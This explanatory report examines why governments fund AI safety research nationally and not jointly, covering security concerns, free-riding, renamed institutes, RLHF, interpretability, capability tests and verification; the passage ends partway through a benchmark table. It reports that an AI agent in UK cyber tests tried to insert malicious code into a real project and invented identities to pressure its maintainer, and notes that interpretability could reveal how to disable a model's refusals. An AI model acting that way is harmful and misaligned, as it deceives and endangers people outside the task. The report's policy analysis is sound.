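# National security and secrecy as reasons governments do not pool money for AI safety research

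## The missing common fund and two explanations for it

Many governments fund research into the safety of artificial intelligence (AI), but they spend almost all of that money through their own institutions. Very little goes into a pooled fund, meaning money that several governments hold or allocate jointly and can spend across borders. Governments do pool money for other costly science. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) cites the ITER project, in which rival powers share the cost of developing fusion power. And since the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, many governments have declared that the risks of AI cross borders and should be addressed through international cooperation.

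There are two main explanations for why governments have no common fund for AI safety research. The security explanation is that they do not want one, because they see advanced AI as a source of national power and cannot cleanly separate safety research from the secrets and capabilities around it. The free-riding explanation is that they would welcome a common fund, but each is waiting for the others to pay.

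### AI safety research and its funders

AI safety research is technical work that aims to make AI systems trustworthy, not just more powerful. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) divides it into four areas. Risk assessment measures how likely and how severe a system's harms are, for instance by testing whether it could help someone carry out a cyberattack. Development covers methods for specifying what a system should do, building it accordingly and checking the result before release. Control means monitoring a running system and stepping in when it misbehaves. Societal resilience, which became a separate area only in 2026, prepares society for the failures that get through, for example by repairing software flaws faster or screening commercial orders for synthetic DNA.

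More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to that agenda, including staff from American and Chinese AI companies, the UK government's institute and a state-backed laboratory in Shanghai. They argue that research on managing AI's risks often benefits competitors as well as partners, much as Boeing and Airbus work together on aviation safety. They make an exception for sensitive intellectual property, and their argument depends heavily on how large that exception is. Agreeing on an agenda also does not commit anyone to fund it.

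Companies, philanthropies and governments all fund AI safety research. The Paris Peace Forum's white paper *Unlocking Public-Interest Research on Cyber-Capable AI* (2026) maps the funders country by country. It describes a field that relied on a small group of specialised donors until late 2023 and still gets most of its money from private and philanthropic sources. Governments have since contributed, but much of their money pays for testing inside government. Neither the Japanese institute nor the new German one, for example, funds outside research.

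### National AI institutes and their network

A national AI institute is a government body that tests advanced AI and researches its risks. The UK set up the first, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI), in November 2023. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both were originally called the "AI Safety Institute". In June 2026, Germany's National Security Council decided to create one, as Wählisch reports in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (2026).

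Much of the institutes' work is evaluating frontier models, the most capable models at a given time, ideally before their release. The institutes need the developers' permission to do this. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, stress that the UK institute has no legal power to make a company share a model, and Wählisch adds that an institute that criticises a developer too forcefully may put future access at risk. This dependence complicates pooling, because an institute cannot freely pass on what a company has shared with it in confidence. Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024), in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, warn that companies might be less willing to sign voluntary testing agreements if they expected the results to be shared more widely. Such commercial secrecy would hamper a joint testing programme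 even among governments that trusted one another completely.

Ten of these bodies launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. They are the institutes and equivalent offices of Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. The network's *Mission Statement* (2024) describes it as a forum for technical expertise and lists four areas of work: research, testing, guidance and the inclusion of other countries. The members qualified each area with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate". The network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and has the same ten members.

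The network appears to have no common budget. Shortly before the launch, Adan and colleagues wrote that it had no secretariat and had needed no dedicated funding, because British and American agencies did most of the organising at their own governments' expense. They proposed joint funding, voluntary at first and later perhaps set by formula. The mission statement does not mention joint funding. Neither does the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the December 2025 press release announcing the UK's new role as coordinator. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), an account of the members' meeting in Seoul, does not mention it either. Omission from public documents is generally weak evidence, but governments rarely leave a new research budget out of a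 press release.

### Pooled funds, coordinated funding and information-sharing

Governments can cooperate on research without pooling any money, and announcements tend to blur the difference.

The foreign ministries of the UK, Germany, Canada, the Netherlands and Australia pay into the Common Good Cyber Fund, which supports cybersecurity non-profits, alongside Craig Newmark Philanthropies, an American donor. So governments can pool money in a field close to national security, at least when the sums are small (a few million dollars in 2026) and the money sustains non-profits rather than frontier research. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI compete hard with one another, but they have pooled money for AI safety itself. Together with several philanthropies, they back the Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund, which an independent administrator runs. The nearest equivalent among governments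 is the UK-led Alignment Project. The Paris Peace Forum counts it as a pooled fund, but CIFAR (2025), a Canadian research organisation, describes Canada's contribution as specifically for Canadian research.

In coordinated funding, governments agree on a programme but each pays for its own share of projects. When the network launched, for example, its members agreed on a joint research agenda for the risks of synthetic content, meaning images, text and sound that AI generates. Governments and philanthropies committed more than $11 million in response, according to *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch...* (2024), a fact sheet from NIST, the American standards agency. Australia paid through its national science agency, South Korea through its own institute's programme and the United States through USAID, its development agency, so each kept control of its own money.

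Information-sharing costs little beyond staff time, but the network's members still hold some things back. In July 2026 the network completed its first best-practice guidance, which advises outside evaluators on choosing benchmarks, making results comparable and drawing out what a model can do. In an accompanying paper, the Canadian institute argued for openness about methods but also for withholding sensitive material, such as test data on chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber risks. The network's first joint test, led by American, British and Singaporean experts in 2024, had avoided this problem. They tested Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta had already published for anyone to download, on general academic knowledge, factual errors and performance in several languages. Without revealing any secrets, they learned that small differences in method can change the results.

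### Public goods, free-riding and dual-use research

Economists call something a public good when nobody can keep others from enjoying it and one person's use does not use it up. A stable climate is the standard example. A club good is not used up either, but the club's members can exclude outsiders, as the operators of a satellite network can. Free-riding means enjoying a good that others have paid for without contributing, and it is a common problem with public goods because nobody can exclude the free-rider.

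*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) applies these terms to AI, and the answer depends on what "safety" means. A world without AI-caused catastrophes is a public good, but the tests, data and techniques that help bring it about need not be, because whoever holds them can withhold them. Some countries might want to do so to keep a technological lead. For example, a government with a reliable test of whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon can publish the test, share it with a few allies, or keep it secret.

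Some of this research is also dual-use, meaning its results can serve harmful or military ends as well as protective ones. Wählisch describes how evaluators often weaken a model's safeguards, give it tools and connect it to the open internet to find out what it could do for an attacker. Methods that draw out a model's full abilities for a tester will also work for an attacker. The tests can also cause damage directly. In July 2026, during cyber tests at the UK institute, an AI agent (a system that takes actions on its own) tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented fake identities to press the project's maintainer into approving it.

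### The security explanation

The security explanation locates the cause in what governments want. Its parts are scattered through the literature. Blomquist and colleagues, for instance, expect that major AI powers may resist sharing safety advances that seem to carry a strategic advantage. They also think that a national-security framing, which presents AI mainly as a matter of state power and protection from enemies, can bring AI safety more money while complicating international collaboration. As a full argument, the explanation needs four premises:

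1. Governments treat advanced AI as a strategic asset, a technology whose control they think too important to leave to markets or to other states.
2. Safety research does not separate cleanly from capabilities or from sensitive information. Work on safety can make systems more powerful as a side effect (a capability externality), and some of it draws on knowledge that governments keep secret.
3. Governments therefore value control of the research above the savings they would make by pooling.
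4. This preference accounts for more of the missing money than free-riding does.

Treating AI as a strategic asset would not by itself stop governments from pooling money for safety research. Boeing and Airbus are rivals and still cooperate on safety. If anything blocks a similar arrangement in AI, it is that safety research is hard to separate from information worth guarding, though some of it is easier to separate than the rest. Adan and colleagues thought that institutes could share their evaluation software at very low risk, but might prefer to withhold details of a model's architecture or the techniques for drawing out its capabilities. If much of the research can be separated, the argument explains only why governments have not pooled money for the rest.

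The claim about control describes a trade-off, since separate programmes have a drawback. The Paris Peace Forum complains that every team evaluates with its own benchmarks, access to models and computing power, so others cannot compare the findings or build on them. According to the security explanation, governments see this drawback and accept it. But they might accept it for more ordinary reasons. Ministers often prefer to spend research money on local universities and jobs, even in fields with no military use. A government might want to control its AI safety money for that reason, which has little to do with secrecy or power.

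The relative weight of secrecy and free-riding is the hardest thing to establish. A government can both guard its research and be unwilling to pay, in which case removing one obstacle would leave the other. The balance probably also differs between countries. The United States has frontier developers to protect, while Kenya, a member of the same network, has far fewer secrets of this kind to lose.

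### The free-riding explanation

The free-riding explanation, by contrast, assumes that governments would all like more safety research, have no objection to doing it together and are not hiding anything. Research that makes AI safer in one place protects people elsewhere, whether or not their government paid for it. A government that does pay bears the whole cost of its contribution but receives only part of the benefit, so each does best if the others fill the fund. When enough governments reason this way, the fund stays small or never opens, although all of them would have been better off with it. Blomquist and colleagues see the same temptation for states, companies and research institutions. But they add, following the economist Mancur Olson, that an actor with enough resources and enough at stake may provide a public good whatever the others do.

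Some of the funding pattern is consistent with free-riding. According to the Paris Peace Forum, the field depends on a small number of funders, most of them in the United States and the United Kingdom. Most G7 countries do not fund the research themselves but base policy on evidence that others have produced and financed. However, the pattern would look much the same if the money simply went where the expertise is.

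Free-riding also explains less as more research is classified, because a government cannot free-ride on research that another keeps secret. National budgets only partly distinguish free-riding from a desire for control. Pure free-riders would spend little at home or abroad, whereas governments that want control would fund their own institutes and leave the common fund empty. But a free-rider might also fund a national institute, because it provides things that waiting for others does not, such as staff who can advise ministers and a working relationship with developers.

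The choice between the explanations matters for policy because the remedies differ. A government that holds out over cost should join once an agreement binds the others to pay and its own share looks fair. The formula that Adan and colleagues had in mind, with contributions that depend on factors such as GDP, is a remedy of this kind. But it would not persuade a government that objects to sharing the research, which would decline to put its evaluation methods or classified findings into a common programme even if its share were zero. That government might be persuaded by a narrower subject, a smaller circle of members, or the trusted intermediaries and selective disclosure that Blomquist and colleagues suggest. With the wrong diagnosis, diplomats could spend years negotiating a fair formula for a fund that the main powers do not want, or design elaborate protection for secrets when the main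 obstacle was that governments were unwilling to pay.

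## What it means for a government to treat AI as a strategic asset

The security explanation assumes that governments treat advanced AI as a strategic asset. Speeches are poor evidence of this, because a minister can call AI vital to the nation and still be willing to fund research on it jointly with other governments, as happens with fusion power. Better evidence is which officials a government puts in charge of the research, what it tells them to do and what it lets them share.

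### How an issue becomes a matter of security

Political scientists use "securitization" to mean turning an ordinary policy issue into a question of national security. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde gave the standard account in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). In their view, somebody with authority has to present the issue as a threat to the survival of something people value, such as the state or its way of life, and an audience of voters, legislators or a small circle of officials has to accept the claim. Danger alone is not enough. Road accidents kill far more people than terrorism does, yet few governments treat traffic as a threat to the nation. Once the audience accepts the claim, leaders can take measures it would otherwise have resisted, such as secrecy, emergency powers or spending with little scrutiny.

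Later scholars added that an issue can also become a security matter through routine administration, as when an agency acquires new duties or begins to classify its files. American policy on AI mostly fits this description. The clearest case is the June 2026 executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, in which President Trump told several agencies to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency, an intelligence service, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to give the government early access to such models, but Trump expressly ruled out compulsory licensing. The exceptional measure is therefore secrecy about the tests, while the companies keep most of their freedom. Measuring what a model could do for an attacker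 is a standard part of safety research, so the American government has classified some of the research in this area.

*From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), a comparison of the United States, the EU and China, argues that securitization theory explains why AI reached the security agenda but does little to explain which measures governments then choose.

### What makes an asset strategic

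Whether leaders are right to call a technology strategic is a separate matter, and Ding and Dafoe (2020), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, propose a formula for it:

Strategic level = importance × externality × nationalization

Importance is the asset's economic or military usefulness. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people other than those who make the decision, so companies and individual branches of the armed forces, left to themselves, give the asset too little attention. "Nationalization" here means how far those wider costs and benefits fall on one country and not on its rivals, and does not refer to state ownership. Because the formula multiplies importance, externality and nationalization, an asset that scores near zero on any of them is not strategic. The M240 machine gun, for instance, is essential to infantry, but most countries can easily build or buy one,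 so it does not need attention from the top of government.

Ding and Dafoe describe three ways in which an asset can become strategic:

- **Cumulative:** the barriers to entry are high and grow with experience. China's makers of aircraft engines still lag behind the leaders, even with state support.
- **Infrastructure:** the asset benefits the whole economy or military far more than its builders can charge for. Railways did this in the nineteenth century.
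- **Dependency:** there are so few suppliers that an enemy could cut off the supply. In the First World War, the British blockade stopped Germany from importing Chilean nitrates, which it needed for explosives.

They saw all three logics in AI but thought the infrastructure logic was the most central, because AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity. They thought policymakers paid too much attention to dependency, especially on computer chips. They also doubted that armies could keep a long lead in uses that build directly on open civilian research, such as image recognition for reconnaissance.

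The case for treating today's frontier models as strategic assets is stronger. Few companies have the money, computing power and know-how to train one, and the models are useful across the economy. Dependency is a worry even in the United States. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), a fact sheet on a national security memorandum, criticises the armed forces' past reliance on single suppliers. The memorandum requires agencies to ensure that nobody can, without prior approval, disable or alter an AI system that American forces depend on. A country that buys its models from abroad has more reason to worry. The nationalization score is less certain, because some developers, including the Chinese company Z.ai, release models that anyone can download.

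Much safety research is important and has a large externality, since a developer that finds a way to prevent accidents captures only part of the benefit. But once the developer publishes the method, rivals can use it too. Ding and Dafoe give basic science publications a zero for nationalization, and they give the ITER fusion project the same score because its gains will spread across countries. By their formula, governments have no strategic reason to guard safety research of this kind.

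The score is higher for research that gives its holder an advantage. A secret set of test questions about biological weapons is useful to the government that has it but loses much of its value if developers can train their models on the answers. Methods for controlling AI agents might also favour one side, because an army can use only systems it can rely on. Trump's memorandum calls for systems that are "robust, steerable, controllable", and the accompanying fact sheet refers to keeping "technological overmatch" over every adversary. Officials who think in these terms may well see research on reliability as a source of military power.

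The first three rows below follow Ding and Dafoe's own examples, and the others extend their method to AI:

| Asset | Important? | Wider costs or benefits? | Does one country gain over its rivals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine guns | Yes | Few | Not applicable |
| ITER | Yes | Yes | No |
| Aircraft engines | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Frontier models | Yes | Yes | Yes, but less if anyone can download them |
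| Published safety methods | Yes | Yes | Hardly |
| Secret tests for weapons and cyber risks | Yes | Yes | Yes, while they stay secret |
| Methods for controlling AI agents | Yes | Yes | Possibly, if unpublished |

The last column partly depends on what governments decide. ITER's gains will spread because its members agreed to share the results, while a safety technique that one government keeps secret favours that government only until others learn it. A government can therefore make a line of research more strategic by classifying it. So governments may not pool their money even where the score is low, and a high score may exist because they refused to.

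Governments also misapply the label. In 1986, the United States treated its whole machine-tool industry as strategic and negotiated limits on imports from Japan and other countries. Ding and Dafoe argue that Japan's dominance was a problem only in certain specialised tools. The limits also held back new suppliers in Belgium, Denmark, Italy and Spain that were beginning to reduce American dependence on Japan. Officials who treat all of AI as one strategic sector could make a similar mistake, guarding harmless safety research along with the sensitive kind and shutting out allies who would have shared the cost. The security explanation can hold even if governments are wrong about what is strategic, provided they act on their belief.

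### New names and mandates

On 14 February 2025, the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced at the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting of defence and foreign-policy leaders, that the UK's AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, describes a new team on criminal misuse, working with the interior ministry, and a partnership with the defence ministry's science laboratory. The institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. In its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025), the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, took the defence partnership as a sign that the government was turning to military and security uses of frontier AI.

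However, Kyle said that the institute's work would not change, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start. If they were right, the institute already had this focus when it helped found the international network, so its concern with security did not stop it from cooperating. The institute also continued its research on accidents. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to a parliamentary committee chair that the government could not ignore risks from the models themselves, as opposed to risks from people misusing them.

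The American institute's mandate changed more. The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (June 2025) announced that the AI Safety Institute would become CAISI. It would still run unclassified tests of models for cyber, biological and chemical risks, under voluntary agreements with developers. It would also compare American systems with those of adversaries, follow the state of international AI competition and look for hidden backdoors in foreign models. Its other duties were to resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad and help secure "U.S. dominance" of international AI standards.

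In autumn 2026 the centre changed its name again, after Trump decided that the government should call AI "super intelligence", or SI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre's current web page, lists almost the same duties as in June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". A change in supervision may matter more. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre to report to it informally, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, although NIST is now inviting comments on its draft guidance for measuring how much AI improves what people can do. Critics fear that the White House could suppress or soften the centre's findings, while others think that being closer to the president could bring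 it more influence and money. Foreign partners would find it harder to treat a testing body that answers to the president's staff as a neutral technical agency.

The international network dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025. The UK government attributed the change to the network's evolving priorities and the pace of AI development, and did not mention security. The new name emphasizes measurement and science, which suggests that members were narrowing their focus to technical work they could still agree on. Two months later, in NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), CAISI said that it would "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network and that its participation was meant to counter authoritarian influence. Every government pursues its interests in such bodies, but few say so in a notice about testing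 methods. The same notice presented testing practices that all ten members had agreed on, so the American stance had not stopped technical cooperation.

France involved its security officials from the beginning, as Germany later did. The General Secretariat for Defence and National Security, which serves the prime minister, and a directorate of the economy ministry jointly steer the French institute, INESIA. The institute links existing bodies, including the national cybersecurity agency and the computer science institute Inria. The French word *sécurité* in its name can mean either "safety" or "security", so the name does little to clarify the institute's focus.

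### Governments that frame AI differently

Singapore placed its AI Safety Institute in a university research centre, and both Americans and Chinese contributed to the Singapore Consensus. Canada set up its institute in 2024 under the industry ministry, and CIFAR runs part of the institute's research. The European Commission deals with AI mainly as a regulator. The EU's AI Act exempts systems used solely for military, defence or national security purposes, because member states keep responsibility for national security.

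China's government has officially called AI a strategic technology since its 2017 AI plan. Two years before that, its industrial plan "Made in China 2025" named ten priority industries. According to *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, the Chinese state treats threats from AI as challenges to social stability and national development, and responds with comprehensive, state-directed regulation. The study concludes that states everywhere tend to treat AI as a security matter, but that their existing institutions shape how they respond.

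If the national-security framing were the main obstacle, governments that use it less should already be pooling money. This is only a rough test, and the EU's research budget fits it, since it combines contributions from 27 countries. But Singapore, Canada and the Commission could have opened a fund for AI safety research without waiting for the United States, and there is no sign that they have. Canada even reserved its contribution to the Alignment Project for Canadian research. Something other than great-power rivalry must be holding these governments back, perhaps cost or the wish to spend research money at home.

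### Party politics and the dislike of regulation

A simpler explanation for the American name changes is that the Trump administration dislikes regulation and wanted to break with its predecessor. Lutnick complained that officials had used national security as a guise for "censorship and regulations". He was accusing others of exaggerating a threat, which is almost the opposite of securitization. Carvao (2025) saw the new name as a turn away from long-term risk mitigation and public accountability and towards innovation, speed and global competitiveness.

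The switch to "super intelligence" looks even more political. *Trump plans to rename AI 'superintelligence'* (IANS, 2026) reports that Trump says "artificial" is the wrong word for the technology and calls for the industry to regulate itself. *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding* (Lawler, 2026) describes the label as part of an effort to change the public story about AI. *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) cites some experts who consider the label more aspirational than accurate.

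The names are therefore weak evidence for the premise. The mandates are stronger evidence, because a dislike of regulation would not explain why the administration kept the tests for weapons risks, added comparisons with adversaries' systems and gave the NSA director authority over which models to designate. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Trump EO Starts the Next Phase of AI Cybersecurity Policy* finds that American strategy documents from 2025 and 2026 consistently present AI as both a national security capability and a strategic economic asset.

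The pattern does not follow party lines. Britain's Labour government adopted the word "security" almost four months before the Republican administration in Washington dropped "safety". Trump's national security memorandum replaced one from the Biden administration. The White House criticised the earlier document for its "ideological mandates", but both administrations thought AI called for such a memorandum. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, presents CAISI as a continuation of the old institute's core mission, with bipartisan support. In June 2026, a House committee advanced a bill by Republican Jay Obernolte to give the centre a basis in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

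Even so, hostility to regulation could keep governments from pooling money. The European Commission belongs to the network and regulates American models. An American official whose job includes resisting foreign rules might not want to help pay for research that could justify them. That official would be protecting American companies from an ally's regulators, and might have no secrets to guard or wish to free-ride.

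### Whether talk of a race creates the race

Governments might also be responding to a rivalry that their own language helped to create. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued this in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), distinguishing the dangers of an actual race, such as developers cutting corners on safety, from the dangers of merely talking about one. If leaders describe AI as a contest that one country will win, officials find it harder to discuss safety with the other side. Each government also has more reason to speed up, which could start a race where none existed.

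Companies have encouraged this kind of talk. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) examines the comments that major AI companies sent the American government, at its request, on its AI Action Plan, and finds that the companies had thoroughly adopted the national-security framing. Amazon, for example, argued that open markets and "technological dynamism" best served both economic and national security interests. According to the paper, the framing turns policy choices with several reasonable answers into questions of national survival. It also suits the companies, which can argue that a regulation they dislike would help China.

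If this is right, the security explanation may describe governments' preferences accurately but make them seem more fixed than they are. Ministers who came to value control because of how they and their advisers talked about AI could come to value it less. But it is hard to show how much the talk contributed, since nobody can observe the same decade without it. Some of the concern is also based on what the systems can do. The AI agent that tried to slip malicious code into a real software project during the UK institute's tests would have worried security officials in any political climate. A government that stops talking about a race also cannot be sure that its rivals will stop.

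Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that talk of an AI race also lowers safety standards. They compare AI with nuclear power during the Cold War, when the engineer Chauncey Starr helped develop formal risk analysis. In this tradition, a risk threshold is the level of risk above which somebody has to act. For nuclear power, Starr proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people accept in everyday life. He thought that in a democracy engineers should estimate risks and society should decide which are acceptable. Khlaaf and West object that AI companies and AI safety organisations now make that decision themselves and invoke competition with China to justify it. Armed forces may then adopt systems that older standards would have ruled out and whose weaknesses an enemy could exploit.

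Their comparison shows that an arms race need not prevent a country from setting strict limits, since the United States set them for nuclear power while competing with the Soviet Union. It does not measure how far talk of a race has lowered standards for AI. Trump's memorandum offers some evidence for each side, because it requires reliable systems and accountable commanders but also directs agencies to adopt AI faster. If Khlaaf and West are right, the effect on funding would differ from what the security explanation predicts. A government that accepts more risk for speed has less reason to pay for safety research at all, so both its national institute and the common fund would go short of money.

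## Why safety research is hard to separate from capabilities and secrets

The second premise of the security explanation is that safety research is hard to separate from capabilities or secrets. A method that makes a model safer may also make it more capable or useful. A finding may show how to do harm. Some studies need access to a frontier model or to information that a state protects.

These problems call for different precautions. Researchers can often leave a harmful detail out of a paper, but that does not help when the whole result is a better way to train models, or when foreign partners would need access to an unreleased model to do the study.

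Safety researchers have worried for years that their work might also make AI more capable and so speed up its development everywhere. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) gives the example of an AI agent with a better model of the world, which can accomplish more but may also be less likely to cause unintended harm. The paper advised researchers to report effects on capability as well as on safety and, as a further precaution, to avoid raising general capability at all. Governments usually have a narrower concern. They would welcome a more capable model at home and object only if their rivals got one too.

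### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The best-known safety method that also made AI more useful is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a language model's answers and mark the ones they prefer. Developers use these judgements to train a second model, the reward model, to predict how much people would like a new answer. They then train the language model to give answers that score highly. Some researchers who developed the method at OpenAI from 2017 saw it as a first step towards more ambitious ways of supervising AI.

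RLHF also turned out to be commercially useful. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with it, had only 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. According to *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*, it performed as well as a model with 175 billion, so even people who cared only about capabilities had reason to be interested. After ChatGPT succeeded in late 2022, safety researchers argued about how much RLHF had contributed. Critics thought it was nearly the only important difference from OpenAI's earlier models and blamed it for setting off a race between Google and Microsoft. Defenders replied that the free chat interface mattered more, that training on examples of good conversations would have worked about as well, and that companies would have developed RLHF soon anyway.

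The overlap between safety and capabilities research is hard to avoid because people prefer competent answers, so training a model to please them also makes it more competent. Some researchers acknowledge this about their own work. *The Expertise Problem* (2022), a paper on learning from specialists' feedback, says that better reward models may add to capabilities. It also warns that they may reduce the expertise needed to train an advanced system, allowing more people to build one for harmful purposes.

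Control over a model is useful whatever the model can do. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that some techniques for making AI do what people intend plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, because precise control also helps malicious users. *Position* (2026), a paper on how censors could use such techniques, argues that they work for any purpose. A government can make a model refuse questions about a massacre with the same procedure a developer uses to make it refuse requests for bomb-making instructions. A democracy might therefore hesitate to develop these methods with a state that censors its citizens, even if it did not fear falling behind.

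RLHF also shows how hard it is to sort research in advance. In 2017, a committee allocating money from several governments could reasonably have classed the method as safety research with little commercial value. OpenAI published it and other developers adopted it, so whatever advantage the United States gained from RLHF did not come from keeping it secret.

### Interpretability

Interpretability is the study of what AI models learn and why they behave as they do. In mechanistic interpretability, researchers try to trace a model's behaviour to the computations inside it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, explains that interpretability matters for safety because tests of behaviour alone can miss problems such as deception.

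People who understand how a machine works can usually improve it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) says that progress in interpretability could lead to more efficient designs and better training as well as better monitoring. Some developers are already trying to improve training this way. Goodfire describes a method called *intentional design*, in which it uses interpretability tools to predict what a model would learn from a piece of training data, then changes the training so that the model learns something else. Its first application reduces hallucinations, the false statements that a model presents as fact. According to *Don't Fight Backprop*, a Cognitive Revolution interview with two Goodfire researchers, the company trained a probe, a small detector that reads the model's internal activity, to recognise hallucinations. It then used the probe to steer the model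 while it was running and to reward it during further training. A model that makes fewer things up is both safer and a better product. The two researchers agreed that such techniques are immature and probably should not be used on frontier models yet.

Sources disagree about whether interpretability research has made leading models more capable. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* discusses Hungry Hungry Hippos, a model design whose inventors drew on interpretability research. A 2024 comment on the piece acknowledges several such cases, but its writer knew of none that improved the best models or kept its advantage as models grew. By contrast, *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* credits many fundamental improvements to long study of attention, the mechanism by which a language model relates words to one another. The disagreement is partly about definitions, because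 the second piece counts informal analysis by ordinary engineers as interpretability.

A cautious government might still worry about a future breakthrough, since one large gain would matter more than many failures. Some supporters of the field have the same concern and would keep powerful findings within a network of researchers who had promised not to use them to build stronger models. Such a network would be a club good, which governments could in principle fund together.

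Interpretability can also help an attacker. Barez and colleagues list malicious exploitation among the field's risks. For example, someone who knows which parts of a model make it refuse harmful requests could try to disable those parts.

Foreign partners could do a great deal of interpretability research without seeing anyone's secrets. Researchers need a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and companies guard the weights of their best models. But other developers publish theirs, and Bengio and colleagues estimate that these open-weight models are only 3 to 12 months behind the frontier. Partners could not use them to study a problem that appears only in the newest models.

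### Tests for dangerous capabilities

Tests of what a model could contribute to a biological or cyber attack do little to make models more capable. But they are hard to separate from secrets because of what the testers have to know and what they find out.

Such tests have become more urgent. Bengio and colleagues report that models now outperform PhD-level experts on some benchmarks of biochemical misuse, and that several developers can no longer rule out a high risk of biological misuse. The research they call for includes uplift studies, which measure how much a model adds to what an attacker could do alone, and studies that deliberately retrain open-weight models for harm to find out how bad the worst case could be. To design a realistic study of either kind, researchers have to work out how an attack might proceed and where the attacker would need help, so their notes would be valuable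 to an actual attacker.

Some tests also require information about the country that runs them. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of estimating how much damage AI could do to a nation's digital infrastructure. Researchers might need detailed knowledge of that infrastructure, including its weaknesses, which few governments would share with a rival.

A good test can even help somebody build a dangerous system, because it gives them a score to improve. Techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities can help developers as well as attackers. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of the instruction to "think step by step", which greatly improved language models' results on many tasks. Evaluators use it to find out what a model can do, and developers have since built it into the standing instructions of some reasoning models.

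Partners can contain much of this problem. A model's tendency to produce false or biased statements and its performance in Swahili are not state secrets. Partners can also withhold sensitive test questions, as the Canadian institute has argued. Early trials suggest that they could run tests together in a secure computing environment that keeps the questions private.

### Checking claims about AI systems

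Verification here means checking a specific claim about an AI system or the resources behind it. Bucknall and colleagues distinguish it from open-ended assessment, such as finding out what data a developer used to train a model. Checking the developer's claim that it used a particular dataset is verification. So is checking a claim about how much computing power a training run used, which governments would need to do if they ever agreed to limit such runs.

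Safety research includes formal verification, in which mathematicians and computer scientists try to prove that a system meets an exact specification, though their methods are still inadequate for language models. It also includes work on audits whose results outsiders can confirm, ways to track the use of specialised chips, and marks that identify AI-generated images and text.

Verification research does little to make AI more capable, because it aims to confirm what somebody already knows about a system. Formal methods are a partial exception, since a proof may reveal properties that the developers had missed. Exposing sensitive information is a larger concern. Inspectors who visit a data centre to count chips may also see how its owners protect it, and partners who design a monitoring device for a chip may need detailed knowledge of that chip. A partner could also hide a flaw in the device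 and later use it to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws. Bengio and colleagues want research on hardware that would let companies and states prove they are keeping their promises without exposing proprietary information.

Unlike most security technology, verification loses much of its value if one country develops it alone. A government has little reason to trust a rival's device that it did not help design and cannot inspect. Each side therefore benefits from the other's involvement, which makes verification a natural subject for joint research.

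### How closely safety scores follow capability

The four cases suggest that entanglement varies a great deal. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to measure one part of it, the link between safety benchmarks and general capability. A benchmark is a standard test for comparing models.

They first collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. After putting all the scores on the same scale, they used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination on which the models differed most. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation, and they used it to give each model a single capability score:

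Capability score of model *i* = (B · PC₁)ᵢ

B is the table of scores, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and PC₁ is the list of weights. Ren and colleagues then ranked the same models on each safety benchmark and compared that ranking with the capability ranking. A correlation of 100% means that the two rankings are identical, so the most capable model is also the safest, and −100% means that one is the reverse of the other. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, and the researchers treated anything below 40% as low.

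| What a high score means | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Understands long texts (used in research on supervising AI) | QuALITY | 88.8% |
| Recognises everyday moral considerations | ETHICS | 82.2% |
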